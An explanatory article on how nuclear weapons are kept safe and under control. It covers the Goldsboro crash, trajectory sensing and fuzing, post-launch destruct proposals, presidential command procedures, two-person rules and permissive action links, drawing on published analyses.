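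Elliott and colleagues report that engineers had widened the arming limits, at the request of the military's nuclear weapons command, so that the warhead would explode even if the missile strayed from its path. The engineers considered this safe because the area closed off around the test was so large. They had also turned one accelerometer to measure vertical motion instead of motion toward the target, to make the burst height more accurate. The limits for the test covered height, vertical speed and sideways speed, but not distance toward the target. Teak's error was almost entirely in that direction, which is probably why the check allowed the warhead to arm.

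Elliott and colleagues judged the safety arrangements adequate and recommended no further precautions. Planners of later high-altitude tests were less satisfied and wanted to be able to destroy both missile and warhead by radio, although the task force had received assurances that the warheads could not explode unless the missiles flew exactly as programmed.

The same tests show how making a weapon more reliable can weaken a safeguard. On a trial flight in December 1957, part of a safing and arming device acted too early and turned the warhead system into a dud. Engineers judged that part unreliable and removed its function. They also installed two safing and arming devices in parallel, so that the signals could still get through if one stuck shut. If each device had a 1-in-100 chance of sticking, independently of the other, both would stick once in 10,000 flights. But either device could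 open by mistake, so having two roughly doubles the chance of a wrong opening. Modern strong links are in series, so both have to open for the signals to pass.

### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed, and the aircraft broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two Mk 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of nearly four megatons, fell out at an altitude between 2,000 and 10,000 feet.

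Each bomb had a pin that kept an electrical generator from starting. The crew could remove it from the cockpit by pulling a lanyard. The pin had to move sideways to come out, which should have made an accidental removal unlikely, but the twisting of the bomb bay was enough to do it. A 1987 Sandia review that Wellerstein quotes describes what happened to the bomb that came closest to exploding:

1. The distortion of the aircraft pulled the pin and armed the generator.
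2. The bomb fell from the bay and pulled out a cable, which turned on its internal power.
3. Pressure switches operated as it descended.
4. Its parachute opened, a timer ran, and its batteries came on.
5. A switch in the bomb sensed the impact with the ground and sent the firing signal.

The signal went no further because one switch, the ready-safe switch, was still set to "safe". Only a crew member could move it, from the cockpit, and nobody had done so.

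The other bomb fell without a working parachute. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarizes Sandia's analysis of the wreckage, completed within weeks of the crash. The timer in this bomb never started the high-voltage battery, so it was not close to a nuclear detonation. The impact turned its switch, the same kind that had saved the first bomb, to the "armed" position, but also damaged the contacts that the bomb needed to fire.

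The 1987 review states that the second bomb's explosive detonated on impact, while Plummer and Greenwood write that the bomb broke apart without any explosion. Searchers recovered a switch in good enough condition to examine, which fits Plummer and Greenwood's version better. They never found one component, which contained highly enriched uranium, and the government obtained an easement that prohibits digging there.

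Eight years after the accident, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) reported his words after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo. Jones was reviewing a popular account of the crash. He corrected some of its errors, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed that the danger had been real. He counted four safety devices and concluded that three had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reported that he also judged the bomb not safe enough for airborne alert.

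The government had long suggested that the bombs' safety features left little or no danger to the public. Some readers of the memo objected that an implosion bomb is very hard to set off by accident. Wellerstein replies that this is irrelevant to Goldsboro, where the danger came from the bomb's own firing system.

In an internal film, a Sandia engineer remarked that some people could say the Goldsboro bomb had "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that every switch but one had operated. The film also mentions more than 30 incidents in which ready-safe switches had operated inadvertently. That number is worrying, but turning it into a probability for Goldsboro would require knowing how often the switches did not operate in similar conditions.

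Jones was right on the main point about the first bomb, because the firing signal would have gone through if the switch had been in the other position. His count of three failures is misleading, because the pressure switches and the timer responded correctly to a real fall. Once the pin was out and the bomb was dropping, the remaining automatic steps were almost certain to follow, so they provided little further protection. At Goldsboro one event operated nearly all of the first bomb's controls, although in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of an accidental detonation negligible, partly because it would take four separate control mechanisms to set off a weapon.

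Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told a meeting in January 1963 that in two crashes, one of them in North Carolina, the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross". His wording was imprecise, because the published analyses of the Goldsboro crash describe a switch that stayed at "safe". But it had some basis, since crossed wires could have supplied the ordinary aircraft current that operated such a switch.

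The lanyards themselves turned out to be a hazard. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had complained about them in 1959 and proposed an arrangement he thought would work better in operations. A programme to remove them had already begun when the aircraft crashed, and Sandia's analysts urged the Air Force to quickly finish removing them from every bomb of this family that flew on airborne alert.

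A modern bomb that fell in the same way might well satisfy its trajectory sensors too. Its main protection would then be the intent strong link, which does the job of the old ready-safe switch but does not open in response to ordinary current.

### Which accidents pass which checks

The open literature has no comparable detail about Russian weapons. The fullest official-style account is by Verkhovtsev, in *Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия*, a 2011 article whose title begins "Ensuring the safety of nuclear weapons". He describes fortified storage sites, and transport equipment that protects warheads against fire, gunshots and overturning. Teams of at least three people carry out each operation under supervision. He claims that Russian and Soviet nuclear munitions have never had an accident, but gives no records to check this against. He writes that their design keeps them safe at every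 stage of their life, but does not mention separation, acceleration or altitude checks. The article is therefore not evidence that Russian designers use these checks, though they may well do so, since the physics is the same.

The table applies the checks to generic American-style weapons. The aircraft breakup case is based on the first Goldsboro bomb, and the launch-pad fire case is based on the Redstone study. Actual weapons differ in which checks they use.

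| Situation | Separation | Sustained acceleration | Elapsed time | Air pressure or altitude | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | No, if the release mechanism is secured | No | No, because nothing starts the timer | Possibly, because the air is already at ground pressure | No |
| Truck crash | Possibly, if the weapon breaks loose | No, because the shock is too short | Only if damage starts the timer | Possibly, as in storage | Very unlikely |
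| Aircraft breakup with a bomb aboard | Yes | A dropped bomb has no boost phase to measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Launch-pad fire | Only if the missile lifts off and falls back | No, unless the sensor malfunctions | Yes, if liftoff has started the timers | No | Only the first steps |
| Real delivery by missile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the flight stays within its limits | Yes |
| Real delivery by bomb | Yes | A dropped bomb has no boost phase to measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

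## What a missile and its warhead do without people after launch

While a warhead's sensors check that it is really in flight, the missile steers itself toward a target that people chose before launch. Each US land-based missile has a guidance computer that stores several target locations from the war plan. According to Borja's *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (2020), the launch crew can pick a stored location or enter another by hand, and sends the missile that choice together with an order to execute. Planners work out the aim points beforehand by comparing the yield and accuracy of the available weapons with the target's size, strength and defences, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* (2020).

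In peacetime the United States aims these missiles at the ocean, so that an accidental launch would not hit another country. Borja quotes a critic who called this little more than public relations, because switching to a wartime target is about as easy as changing television channels. The ocean setting may still help if a missile launches through a malfunction, but it does not protect against a mistaken order, because the crew supplies the target as part of the launch.

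### Five minutes of steering

A ballistic missile can navigate without any radio signal. Accelerometers measure how hard the engines are pushing it, gyroscopes track which way it points, and an onboard computer adds up the changes to get its speed and position. The computer compares these with the planned values and adjusts the thrust to reduce the difference. In an intercontinental missile, this lasts about five minutes. The upper stage then releases one or more re-entry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that hold the warheads.

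After release, the warhead coasts for 20 to 25 minutes along an arc "governed entirely by Newtonian mechanics", according to *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024). Allen and Levin also write that re-entry vehicles can steer themselves, which is hard to reconcile with that description. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) explains that for the US submarine missile Trident II, most of the error at the target comes from small discrepancies in speed and direction at release.

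Those discrepancies have to be tiny. Suppose that a warhead's speed is wrong by 0.1 metres per second, out of roughly 7,000, when it starts to coast. Over 25 minutes the drift alone comes to

0.1 m/s × 1,500 s = 150 m

The error in range is usually several times larger than this, because a warhead that is slightly too fast also stays in flight longer. Planners express accuracy as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point in which half of the warheads should land. Kristensen and colleagues put the CEP at about 100 metres for Trident II and 160 metres for the land-based Minuteman III.

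### Four ways to time an explosion

A nuclear explosion well above the ground spreads its blast over a wide area and can avoid significant fallout. To crush a missile silo or bunker, the weapon has to explode on the ground or just above it. Planners choose the height to suit the target, and the fuze has to detonate the warhead at that height while it is falling very fast.

A contact fuze fires when the weapon hits something. It needs no estimate of height, but it cannot set off the weapon in the air, and it must fire before the impact wrecks the weapon. A timer fires a set interval after an earlier event, so its accuracy depends on the flight going as planned. For a warhead descending at 3 kilometres per second, a timing error of a tenth of a second moves the explosion by 300 metres.

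Air-pressure fuzes fire when the surrounding air reaches the pressure expected at the chosen height. They send out no signal that an enemy could detect or jam, but weather affects the height at which they fire. Near sea level, pressure changes by about 12 hectopascals for every 100 metres of height. If the pressure over the target is 24 hectopascals lower than planners assumed, the weapon will explode about 200 metres too low.

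A radar fuze measures height directly by sending radio pulses toward the ground and timing the echo. The height is half the distance the pulse travels, or

h = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. An echo that returns after 4 millionths of a second means a height of 600 metres. The weather hardly matters, though an enemy can try to jam the signal. Designers often combine methods. On the Hiroshima bomb, clocks and pressure switches held the radar back until the bomb had fallen most of the way.

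### The fuze of the W76-1

The W76-1, a 100-kiloton warhead for Trident II and the most numerous in the US stockpile, has the most adaptive fuze in the published record. The original W76's fuze detonated the warhead at a fixed height, which people set before launch. If the warhead was going to land long or short, it still exploded at that height, in the wrong place.

Kristensen and colleagues describe how the new fuze aims to make the warhead explode within a dome-shaped space above the target, where the explosion would destroy it. The fuze first measures the warhead's altitude when it is still 60 to 80 kilometres up, where the air is too thin to have slowed it much. A warhead that is higher than planned at that moment will overshoot its aim point, and a lower one will fall short. The fuze then uses the difference in altitude to calculate a burst height that should put the explosion inside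 the dome.

This helps a warhead that is about to fly over its target, because it can explode on the way past. It helps much less when the warhead would land short. Planners therefore move the aim point beyond the target by about one CEP, so that the fuze can correct more of the errors. Altitude gives little information about sideways errors, so a warhead far enough to one side will still miss.

The effect is largest against hardened targets, meaning structures built to survive blast. Kristensen and colleagues assumed a 100-kiloton explosion, a CEP of about 100 metres and a silo that can survive anything below 10,000 pounds per square inch, or nearly 700 times normal air pressure. With the old fuze, the warhead had to land within about 100 metres of such a silo to destroy it. The standard formula for the chance of landing within a distance r is

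P = 1 − 0.5^(r²/CEP²)

If r equals the CEP, P is 50 percent. With a CEP of 160 metres, P is 24 percent.

They calculated that the new fuze raises the chance of destroying the target from about 50 percent to 86 percent, with no change in the missile's accuracy. Three warheads with the old fuze would do about as well, since the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. They therefore write that the fuze triples the killing power of the force. They consider targets that can survive only 2,000 pounds per square inch far more common, and estimate that the new fuze raises the chance of destroying one from 83 percent to 99 percent.

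The 86 percent is the chance that a working warhead explodes close enough to a silo to destroy it. Pentagon planners multiply such a figure by the probability that the weapon arrives, which depends on its reliability, on whether it survives an enemy strike before launch and on enemy defences. The article's main example is an attack on Russia's 136 silos with two warheads each. If every warhead arrived, about 3 silos would survive on average. If each had a 90 percent chance of arriving, a figure chosen here for illustration, about 7 would. Each surviving silo could still hold a missile with several warheads, and the calculation assumes that Russia has not launched its missiles.

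Estimates of the overall gain differ. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press thought the new fuzes had roughly doubled the destructive power of the US submarine fleet.

NNSA, which builds the warheads, maintains that the refurbished W76-1 "does not provide new military capabilities". *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (Physics Today, 2017) reports that NNSA declined to comment on the article by Kristensen and colleagues. The British Ministry of Defence, whose submarines carry the same fuzing system, said the system replaced obsolete parts and left the warhead's destructive power unchanged. Even if the yield is unchanged, a warhead can destroy more targets if it explodes in a better place.

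Other official statements support the critics. In its budget documents for 2016, the Pentagon said the fuze added "an efficient hard target kill capability". In 1997 Rear Admiral George Nanos, who directed the Navy's missile programme, wrote that a modified fuze and Trident II's accuracy would together let the older warhead meet the missile's original requirement against hard targets.

Russian specialists disagreed in the Russian International Affairs Council's *U.S. Nuclear Warheads' Scary Modernization*. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general, argued that the W76 is too light for attacking silos and that the United States would use its larger warheads instead. Alexey Arbatov accepted that the new fuze made hard targets vulnerable, but he doubted that Moscow was worried, because it was putting new heavy missiles into the same silos. Dvorkin offered no calculation, and his objection is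 mainly about which warheads American planners would choose. The evidence from Nanos and the budget documents seems stronger on what the warhead can do.

Dvorkin also said that the method had been known for about 20 years and that Russia was probably doing the same. By his account, a warhead that is falling short explodes on contact with the ground, and one that is going long explodes in the air at its closest point to the target. He said the miss is estimated earlier, when the engines stop.

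### Choosing a moment

The W76-1's fuze has a predecessor on the W88, a larger Trident warhead. The Navy commissioned that earlier fuze in the early 1980s, and Kristensen and colleagues quote a description of it as "an early and sophisticated use of artificial intelligence in a weapon". The fuze takes a measurement and applies a fixed calculation to it, which few people would now call artificial intelligence. But it does more than carry out a stored instruction, because nobody knows before launch at what height the warhead will explode.

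The fuze can change only the time, and therefore the height, of the explosion. It calculates these from a target and an aim point that planners have already supplied. If the altitude reading shows that the warhead will miss badly, the fuze cannot choose another target. No sensor on board could detect that the silo below is empty or that the war began with a false alarm, so the warhead would explode with the same precision even if the launch order was a mistake.

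### Why test missiles have a destruct command and armed ones do not

If a missile goes off course during a test flight, a range safety officer can destroy it by sending a radio signal that sets off explosives on its airframe. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that an officer came within seconds of doing this on the third test of Trident II.

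The Navy has since looked for ways to automate this decision on test flights. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes a system that would compare the missile's position with an approved path and destroy the missile if it strayed from that path. Space rockets already use such systems. Brigadier General Wayne Monteith, who commanded the launch range at Cape Canaveral, said they were safer than a person because a person might make a mistake, while "software's not going to". Borja's account of the Mars Polar Lander challenges that claim. In 1999, the lander's software mistook a disturbance during the descent for a landing and shut off the engines, as its specification required, and the spacecraft crashed.

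Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, a technology executive, write that nobody can recall or deactivate an armed US land-based, sea-based or cruise missile after launch. The evidence is indirect because the designs are secret. In 1990 Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors and asked officials, but found no official study of recalling or deactivating armed missiles in flight, and no device for doing so.

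Strategic Air Command refused to put destruct mechanisms on operational missiles because it feared sabotage, according to Allen and Levin, who draw on reporting by the journalist Eric Schlosser. The command worried that the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. General Power, who headed the command, also worried that people with inside knowledge could turn the missiles into duds.

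This objection is strong because a single stolen destruct code could disable a large part of the force, whereas a faulty lock disables one weapon. The owner might not find out about the theft until the missiles were in the air, and even the suspicion that an enemy had the code would weaken deterrence. A destruct command protects the "never" half of the always/never rule, but Strategic Air Command was unwilling to weaken the "always" half to get that protection.

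### Frankel's proposal

Frankel thought the military had weighed the risks wrongly. He argued that an unauthorized launch during the Cold War may not have been much less likely than an authorized one, yet governments had spent almost nothing on dealing with it. He also pointed to a 1971 US-Soviet agreement, which requires the owner of a nuclear weapon to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage" if an accident or unauthorized act might lead to its detonation. Frankel read this as a promise that the United States had no means of keeping for a missile in flight. The text does not plainly require a destruct system to be built in advance, but without one the owner could do little to keep the promise after launch.

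His system would work in five steps:

1. Radars, satellites or sensors near the silos detect a launch.
2. The information goes to a control centre.
3. People with the authority to order a launch determine whether anyone authorized this one, and whether to abort it.
4. Satellites relay a coded signal to the missile or its re-entry vehicles, which destroys them.
5. The owner tells the threatened country what has happened.

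Below the level of command that can order a launch, he wanted different people to control launching missiles and destroying them. He expected ordinary radio equipment to be enough, because a satellite in high orbit would need to transmit only about 12 watts.

Step five limits the choice of method. The cheapest signal would disarm the warhead, but the other country would still see it coming on radar and might retaliate. Destroying the missile while its engines burned would avoid that, but the five-minute burn might be too short to detect a launch at sea and establish that nobody had ordered it. The remaining option is to destroy the warhead during its long coast through space. An ordinary explosion there might look like a trick, so Frankel considered exploding the warhead at very low nuclear yield, far above the Earth, where the other side's satellites could confirm it by the X-rays. It would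 be hard to persuade any government to accept a safety system that sets off a small nuclear explosion, and he kept conventional explosives as an alternative.

Frankel took the sabotage objection seriously. If there were about four billion possible codes and the missile accepted no more than 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of guessing the code would be about 1 in 43 million. Encryption and regular changes would protect the code against eavesdroppers. Espionage was the hardest threat to counter, and Frankel proposed storing the codes in separate places and splitting some of them, so that a spy in one centre could not get enough to disarm the country. He quoted the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy as saying, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk," but admitted that no arrangement reduces the risk to zero.

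He answered Bundy by proposing a second code that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct receiver. The receivers would stay on in peacetime and in a crisis. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack, they would send the disable code, and a stolen destruct code would then be useless.

This solves much of the problem in principle, but it requires another message to get through. If an attack has damaged the communication links, the missiles may fly with their receivers still on. Frankel suggested keeping the disable codes high in the chain of command even when lower levels held the launch codes, so that the control centre could still destroy a missile that someone lower down had fired through a misunderstanding. The retired submarine commanders he spoke to were extremely uncomfortable with the idea, mainly because it made the weapons more complex and less reliable.

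The disable code also does not cover launch on warning, which means launching after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. A recall might matter most in that case. Frankel wanted the receivers to stay on then, so that leaders would have about 20 more minutes to find out whether the attack was real. But this would leave the missiles exposed to a stolen code in the kind of war where an enemy would have most reason to use one.

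The extra time might also change what leaders do. Frankel argued that it would make launch on warning more credible and so a better deterrent. But a president who believes a launch can be undone may order one sooner, and the other side, seeing hundreds of missiles on its radars, would have no reason to wait for them to be destroyed. Frankel acknowledged that leaders might use the system to "play chicken", but thought this unrealistic given the previous forty years.

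Proposals for stopping a missile after launch have come back several times. Cole (2001) reported in *Strategic Weapons* that former Senator Sam Nunn wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to fit self-destruct devices, which he expected to be cheaper and more effective than missile defence against an accidental or unauthorized launch. Allen and Levin want Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman III, to have an abort link that carries signals only to the missile. They argue that secure radio is far better than it was when Strategic Air Command refused the idea. The link would work during boost and coasting, but on re-entry a layer of electrically charged gas around the vehicle blocks radio, leaving only a few seconds before the explosion.

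Better encryption addresses the concern about hostile radio signals but does less to protect against insiders. Allen and Levin concede that their scheme depends on nobody having tampered with the electronics.

### Missiles and bombers

People cannot control a ballistic missile without an abort link after launch, so any check on whether the warning is real, the order genuine or the target right has to be complete before then. American safeguards follow this pattern because, according to War on the Rocks, they concentrate on preventing use before the president has authorized it. The flight time of about half an hour is useful only to the country under attack, since the leaders who ordered the launch cannot act on new information about their own missiles.

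Commanders have hours to recall a bomber, and its crew can receive the new order and turn round. Strategic Air Command relied on this during airborne alert, using a procedure it called positive control. A bomber sent toward the Soviet Union would fly to a set point and turn back unless it received a coded order to go on, so a bomber with a broken radio would not attack. An abort link on a missile would have the opposite default, because the attack would continue if the message failed to arrive. However, aircraft that commanders can launch early and call back spend a lot of time in the air with nuclear weapons, which risks accidents like the crashes at Palomares and Thule.

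Like a warhead in space, a bomb or cruise missile cannot be recalled after the bomber's crew releases it. Crews release cruise missiles much farther from the target than bombs, so human control ends earlier, and the missile may then fly for hours with nobody able to stop it. Frankel thought that cruise missiles would be easier to fit with a destruct system than ballistic missiles, because a computer already steers them all the way. A coded message could disarm the warhead and send the missile toward an empty stretch of ocean, climbing so that others could see it had turned away. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo with a range of thousands of kilometres, would presumably also leave time for a recall, if a signal could reach it under water.

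## How the human order reaches the weapon

A US warhead can carry its trajectory signal on board, because nobody can enter it during flight, but a person has to enter the intent signal from outside. The Department of Defense says that the operator supplies the information and that equipment converts it into the pulse pattern the strong link accepts. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), that equipment is also outside the weapon.

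If the weapon kept the intent signal in its memory, a damaged circuit might release it, and the strong link would open just as it would if a crew member had sent the signal. An accidental match is very unlikely only if the right pattern is not already stored in the weapon.

The Goldsboro accident showed why the right trajectory is not enough by itself. If a person's signal alone were enough, someone could enter it by mistake and the weapon could explode in its bunker. Elliott describes a design in which the stored trajectory signal has to pass through the intent strong link, so it cannot reach its own strong link until a person has acted. Nuclear demolition charges were an exception. Soldiers were to carry them to the target and set them off with a timer, so there was no flight to measure. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Anderson's (2020) textbook on security engineering, explains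 that a special container took the place of the trajectory check.

Anderson sums up the American rule as "authorization, environment, intent". Intent and authorization are separate conditions because a bomber crew acting without orders could still intend to drop its bomb. The intent strong link protects against accidents, while the United States relies on codes, procedures and the presence of other people to stop unauthorized people.

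### From the president to the crews

A military aide carrying a briefcase called the "football" follows the president everywhere. It holds communications equipment and a short book of prepared attack options. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), an order would begin with the officer in charge of the National Military Command Center, in the Pentagon, connecting the president with advisers. The president can pick one of the options, ask planners for a new one or do nothing.

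To give an order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code only confirms that the speaker is the president. The card does not hold the launch codes, although many people think it does. The command centre then writes an emergency action message, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. It could send the message within a minute. The crews receive it seconds later, take a sealed card from a locked safe and compare its codes with those in the message.

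Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, distinguish authenticating codes from enabling codes. An authenticating code certifies that the person giving the order is entitled to give it, and an enabling code unlocks a missile or warhead. The president's card has only an authenticating code, while the crews receive both kinds.

It is unclear whether the secretary of defense has to take part. Lewis and Tertrais quote a Pentagon official who testified in 2017 that the order runs from the president through the secretary to Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces. William Perry, a former secretary, says that the order can go straight to the commanders and that the secretary has no authority to stop it. In an Air Force doctrine document, the order passes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The dispute is mainly about who confirms and passes on the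 order, since the president needs nobody's approval.

Officers at the command centre can still ask questions, and military law requires them to refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. This safeguard is strongest when the president calls unexpectedly and no attack is under way. If missiles are approaching, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that the system exists to remove obstacles to a presidential launch rather than to make anyone deliberate.

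The crews have even less opportunity to judge the order. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in an underground launch centre would have almost no information about why the order came or whether it was lawful. Air Force procedures require them to make sure that it is "valid and authentic", according to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations*, and their training prepares them to respond quickly. Strategic Command also measures the crews' reliability. A 2020 instruction, examined in Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), defines this as the probability that they receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit the weapon, so a crew that stops to question a valid order counts as a failure.

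### Keys and votes

A squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers each. Each crew authenticates the order, enters the plan, unlocks the missiles with the codes it has received and turns its keys at the set time. Each crew's key turn counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. Knight-Boyle notes that the launch would therefore go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused. The missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives.

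The two-vote rule is a compromise between "always" and "never". No single crew can launch at once by itself, but the squadron can still fire after losing several crews. Suppose that each crew has a one-in-ten chance of being unable to vote, independently of the others. If the missiles needed all five votes, the launch would fail with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

With two votes needed, it fails only if no crew or just one crew can vote:

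0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.05 percent

The price is that three crews with doubts about an order cannot prevent the launch.

On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the key that fires the missiles. Knight-Boyle reports that four officers take part in the launch, which could happen about 15 minutes after the order. Much of the crew also has to help, since the submarine must first reach the right depth and speed. Bombers generally fly with their weapons locked, according to Elliott, and can receive the unlocking codes later by radio.

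### The two-person rule

The US Department of Defense requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. They must have passed a reliability screening and understand the task, so that each can notice if another does something wrong.

Lewis and Tertrais found that countries divide the ability to carry out a nuclear order in several ways. Some equipment requires actions by two people or two parts of a code. Some countries require by law that a second official be present to verify an order. Others send separate orders down two chains of command, for example one for missiles and one for warheads. A single leader can have sole authority to give the order under any of these arrangements, because they divide only the ability to carry it out.

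The rule works only if people actually check each other. If one person misses an error one time in ten, five people who check independently should all miss it only once in 100,000. Anderson contrasts this with an incident in 2007, when US airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a bomber. The storage area's schedule was out of date. One ground crew didn't wait for the inspection to finish, and another didn't look through the small windows that would have shown the warheads were real. The driver called in the missiles' numbers, but nobody at the control centre checked them. The navigator looked only at the wing without the live warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours. The checks failed together because the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal one and relied on one another.

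A second person can also stop a launch. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. By Anderson's account, three officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

In 1979, George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a way to enforce a similar rule with mathematics. For example, if the secret code is 7, a straight line can start at height 7 and rise by 3 with each step to the right. One official gets the point at height 10 after one step, another gets the point at height 13 after two steps, and a third gets the point at height 16 after three. Any two of them can redraw the line and follow it back to 7. One official alone learns nothing about the code, because a line through a single point could start at any height.

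### Permissive action links

Procedures alone gave the United States little control over weapons on allied bases. On runways in Germany and Turkey, American visitors found aircraft ready to take off with working US nuclear weapons and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. The visitors asked the sentry at the German base what he would do if the pilot suddenly started to leave. He said he would shoot the pilot, but Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb.

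President Kennedy ordered technical locks for the roughly 7,000 US weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands. Elliott dates his order, National Security Action Memorandum 160, to 6 June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although Anderson presents it as a response to the crisis. Elliott stresses control over allies as a motive. Anderson writes that officials justified the policy to Congress on that basis, but that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, worried most about an American officer who might use a weapon without permission.

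The locks became known as permissive action links (PALs). A PAL prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The earliest electromechanical ones allowed unlimited attempts, so a thief with enough time might have guessed the code. Later types lock after a few wrong codes. The most advanced accept several codes, so that commanders can release one group of weapons while the rest stay locked. They also accept a training code, which makes the weapon simulate arming.

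Development of the new locks began in about 1961, but twenty years later about half the US warheads in Europe still had the simplest kind of code lock. Maintenance was one difficulty, because a technician who unlocks a weapon to change its battery must not learn how to unlock all the others. Anderson explains that designers solved this with calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Designers can calculate each weapon's code from a central code without the weapon's code revealing the central one.

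Not every US weapon uses a PAL. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes two other coded systems. The Positive Enable System blocks the launch of land-based missiles, and the Code Enable System blocks the first stage of arming for bombs and cruise missiles. The table draws on this manual, the current handbook, and Elliott's 2005 list of the stockpile.

| US weapon | Coded locks | What has to come from outside the crew |
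|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Positive Enable System | A launch code |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Trident Coded Control Device | An authorization code |
| Bombs and cruise missiles on strategic bombers | Code Enable System and PALs | An authorization code, and the PAL code if the weapon is still locked |
| Bombs for fighter aircraft | PALs | The PAL code |

It is uncertain whether missile warheads also have their own locks. Elliott lists them as unknown. Knight-Boyle writes that the emergency action message unlocks both missiles and warheads, but does not describe the warhead lock.

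The United States adds a separate chain of command for bombs that allied aircraft would carry. NATO commanders send the mission to the allied unit, and American commanders send the release order to the US unit that guards the bombs. The guards hand over a bomb only after valid orders arrive through both channels.

American submarines were the last to get a lock that requires a code from outside. According to Knight-Boyle, a crew that had lost contact with its leaders could still technically launch until 1997. Her source for that date is a 1995 Pentagon report, which could only have given the planned completion date. But Elliott wrote in 2005 that a submarine crew needed no outside code. The Department of Defense now states that crews do need one, so his account is out of date and may have been wrong when he wrote it.

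### Britain and other states

British submarines carry Trident II missiles too, but their crews can launch without a code from outside. Anderson writes that the arming material is in safes under the officers' control, along with a letter from the prime minister about when to use the weapons. If the officers agree, they can fire. The British government worried that under the American system an attack could kill its leaders and leave a submarine unable to arm its missiles.

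*The UK's nuclear deterrent*, published by the UK government in July 2025, states that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. It does not discuss codes, so the description of the safes depends on Anderson. If he is right, the crew is physically able to launch without the prime minister's order, because the order does not unlock anything. The crew still has to decide whether an order is genuine, and protection against an unauthorised launch depends on the officers.

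Less is known about the other nuclear-armed states. Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as known to have enabling locks. China and India are not on their list, perhaps only because nobody has publicly confirmed such locks there. Anderson writes that the United States has at times offered control technology to other countries, including potentially hostile ones, because it considered accidental war more dangerous than sharing the technology.

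In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the nuclear codes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. It is unclear whether all three must take part, but the system is supposed to prevent any one person from issuing the launch command. But War on the Rocks says Russia, like France and the United States, treats the decision as the president's own. The two accounts are compatible if the Russian president decides alone but needs others to send the order. In France, the president alone can give the order.

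China has published little about launch authority. A 2004 Chinese military text suggests that the Central Military Commission, a body of senior generals and party officials, holds it, or perhaps the commission's chairman alone, though later reforms may have changed this. According to War on the Rocks, decisions in India and Pakistan would probably be collective, as in Britain and Israel, even where the prime minister could legally decide alone. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making Individual Versus Group Process* concludes that authority appears to rest with a single leader in nearly every nuclear-armed state. None of these sources establishes what an Indian crew would physically need to launch.

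### Two ways to disable a weapon

Locks delay a thief who has seized a weapon, but one with enough time might defeat them. Some US weapons therefore also have systems that can make the weapon useless. The Department of Defense describes two such systems, and neither is on every weapon.

A person must start command disablement, which nonviolently disables essential parts of the warhead so that the weapon cannot work. Guards about to lose a base could use it instead of following Agnew's advice to shoot the bomb.

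The active protection system automatically damages or destroys the weapon's critical parts when it senses an attempt to reach them without permission, so it works even if the guards are dead or nobody has noticed the theft. A sensor fault or a careless repair could also ruin a good weapon, so technicians have to switch off the protection before they work on the weapon, which according to Anderson takes a separate code.

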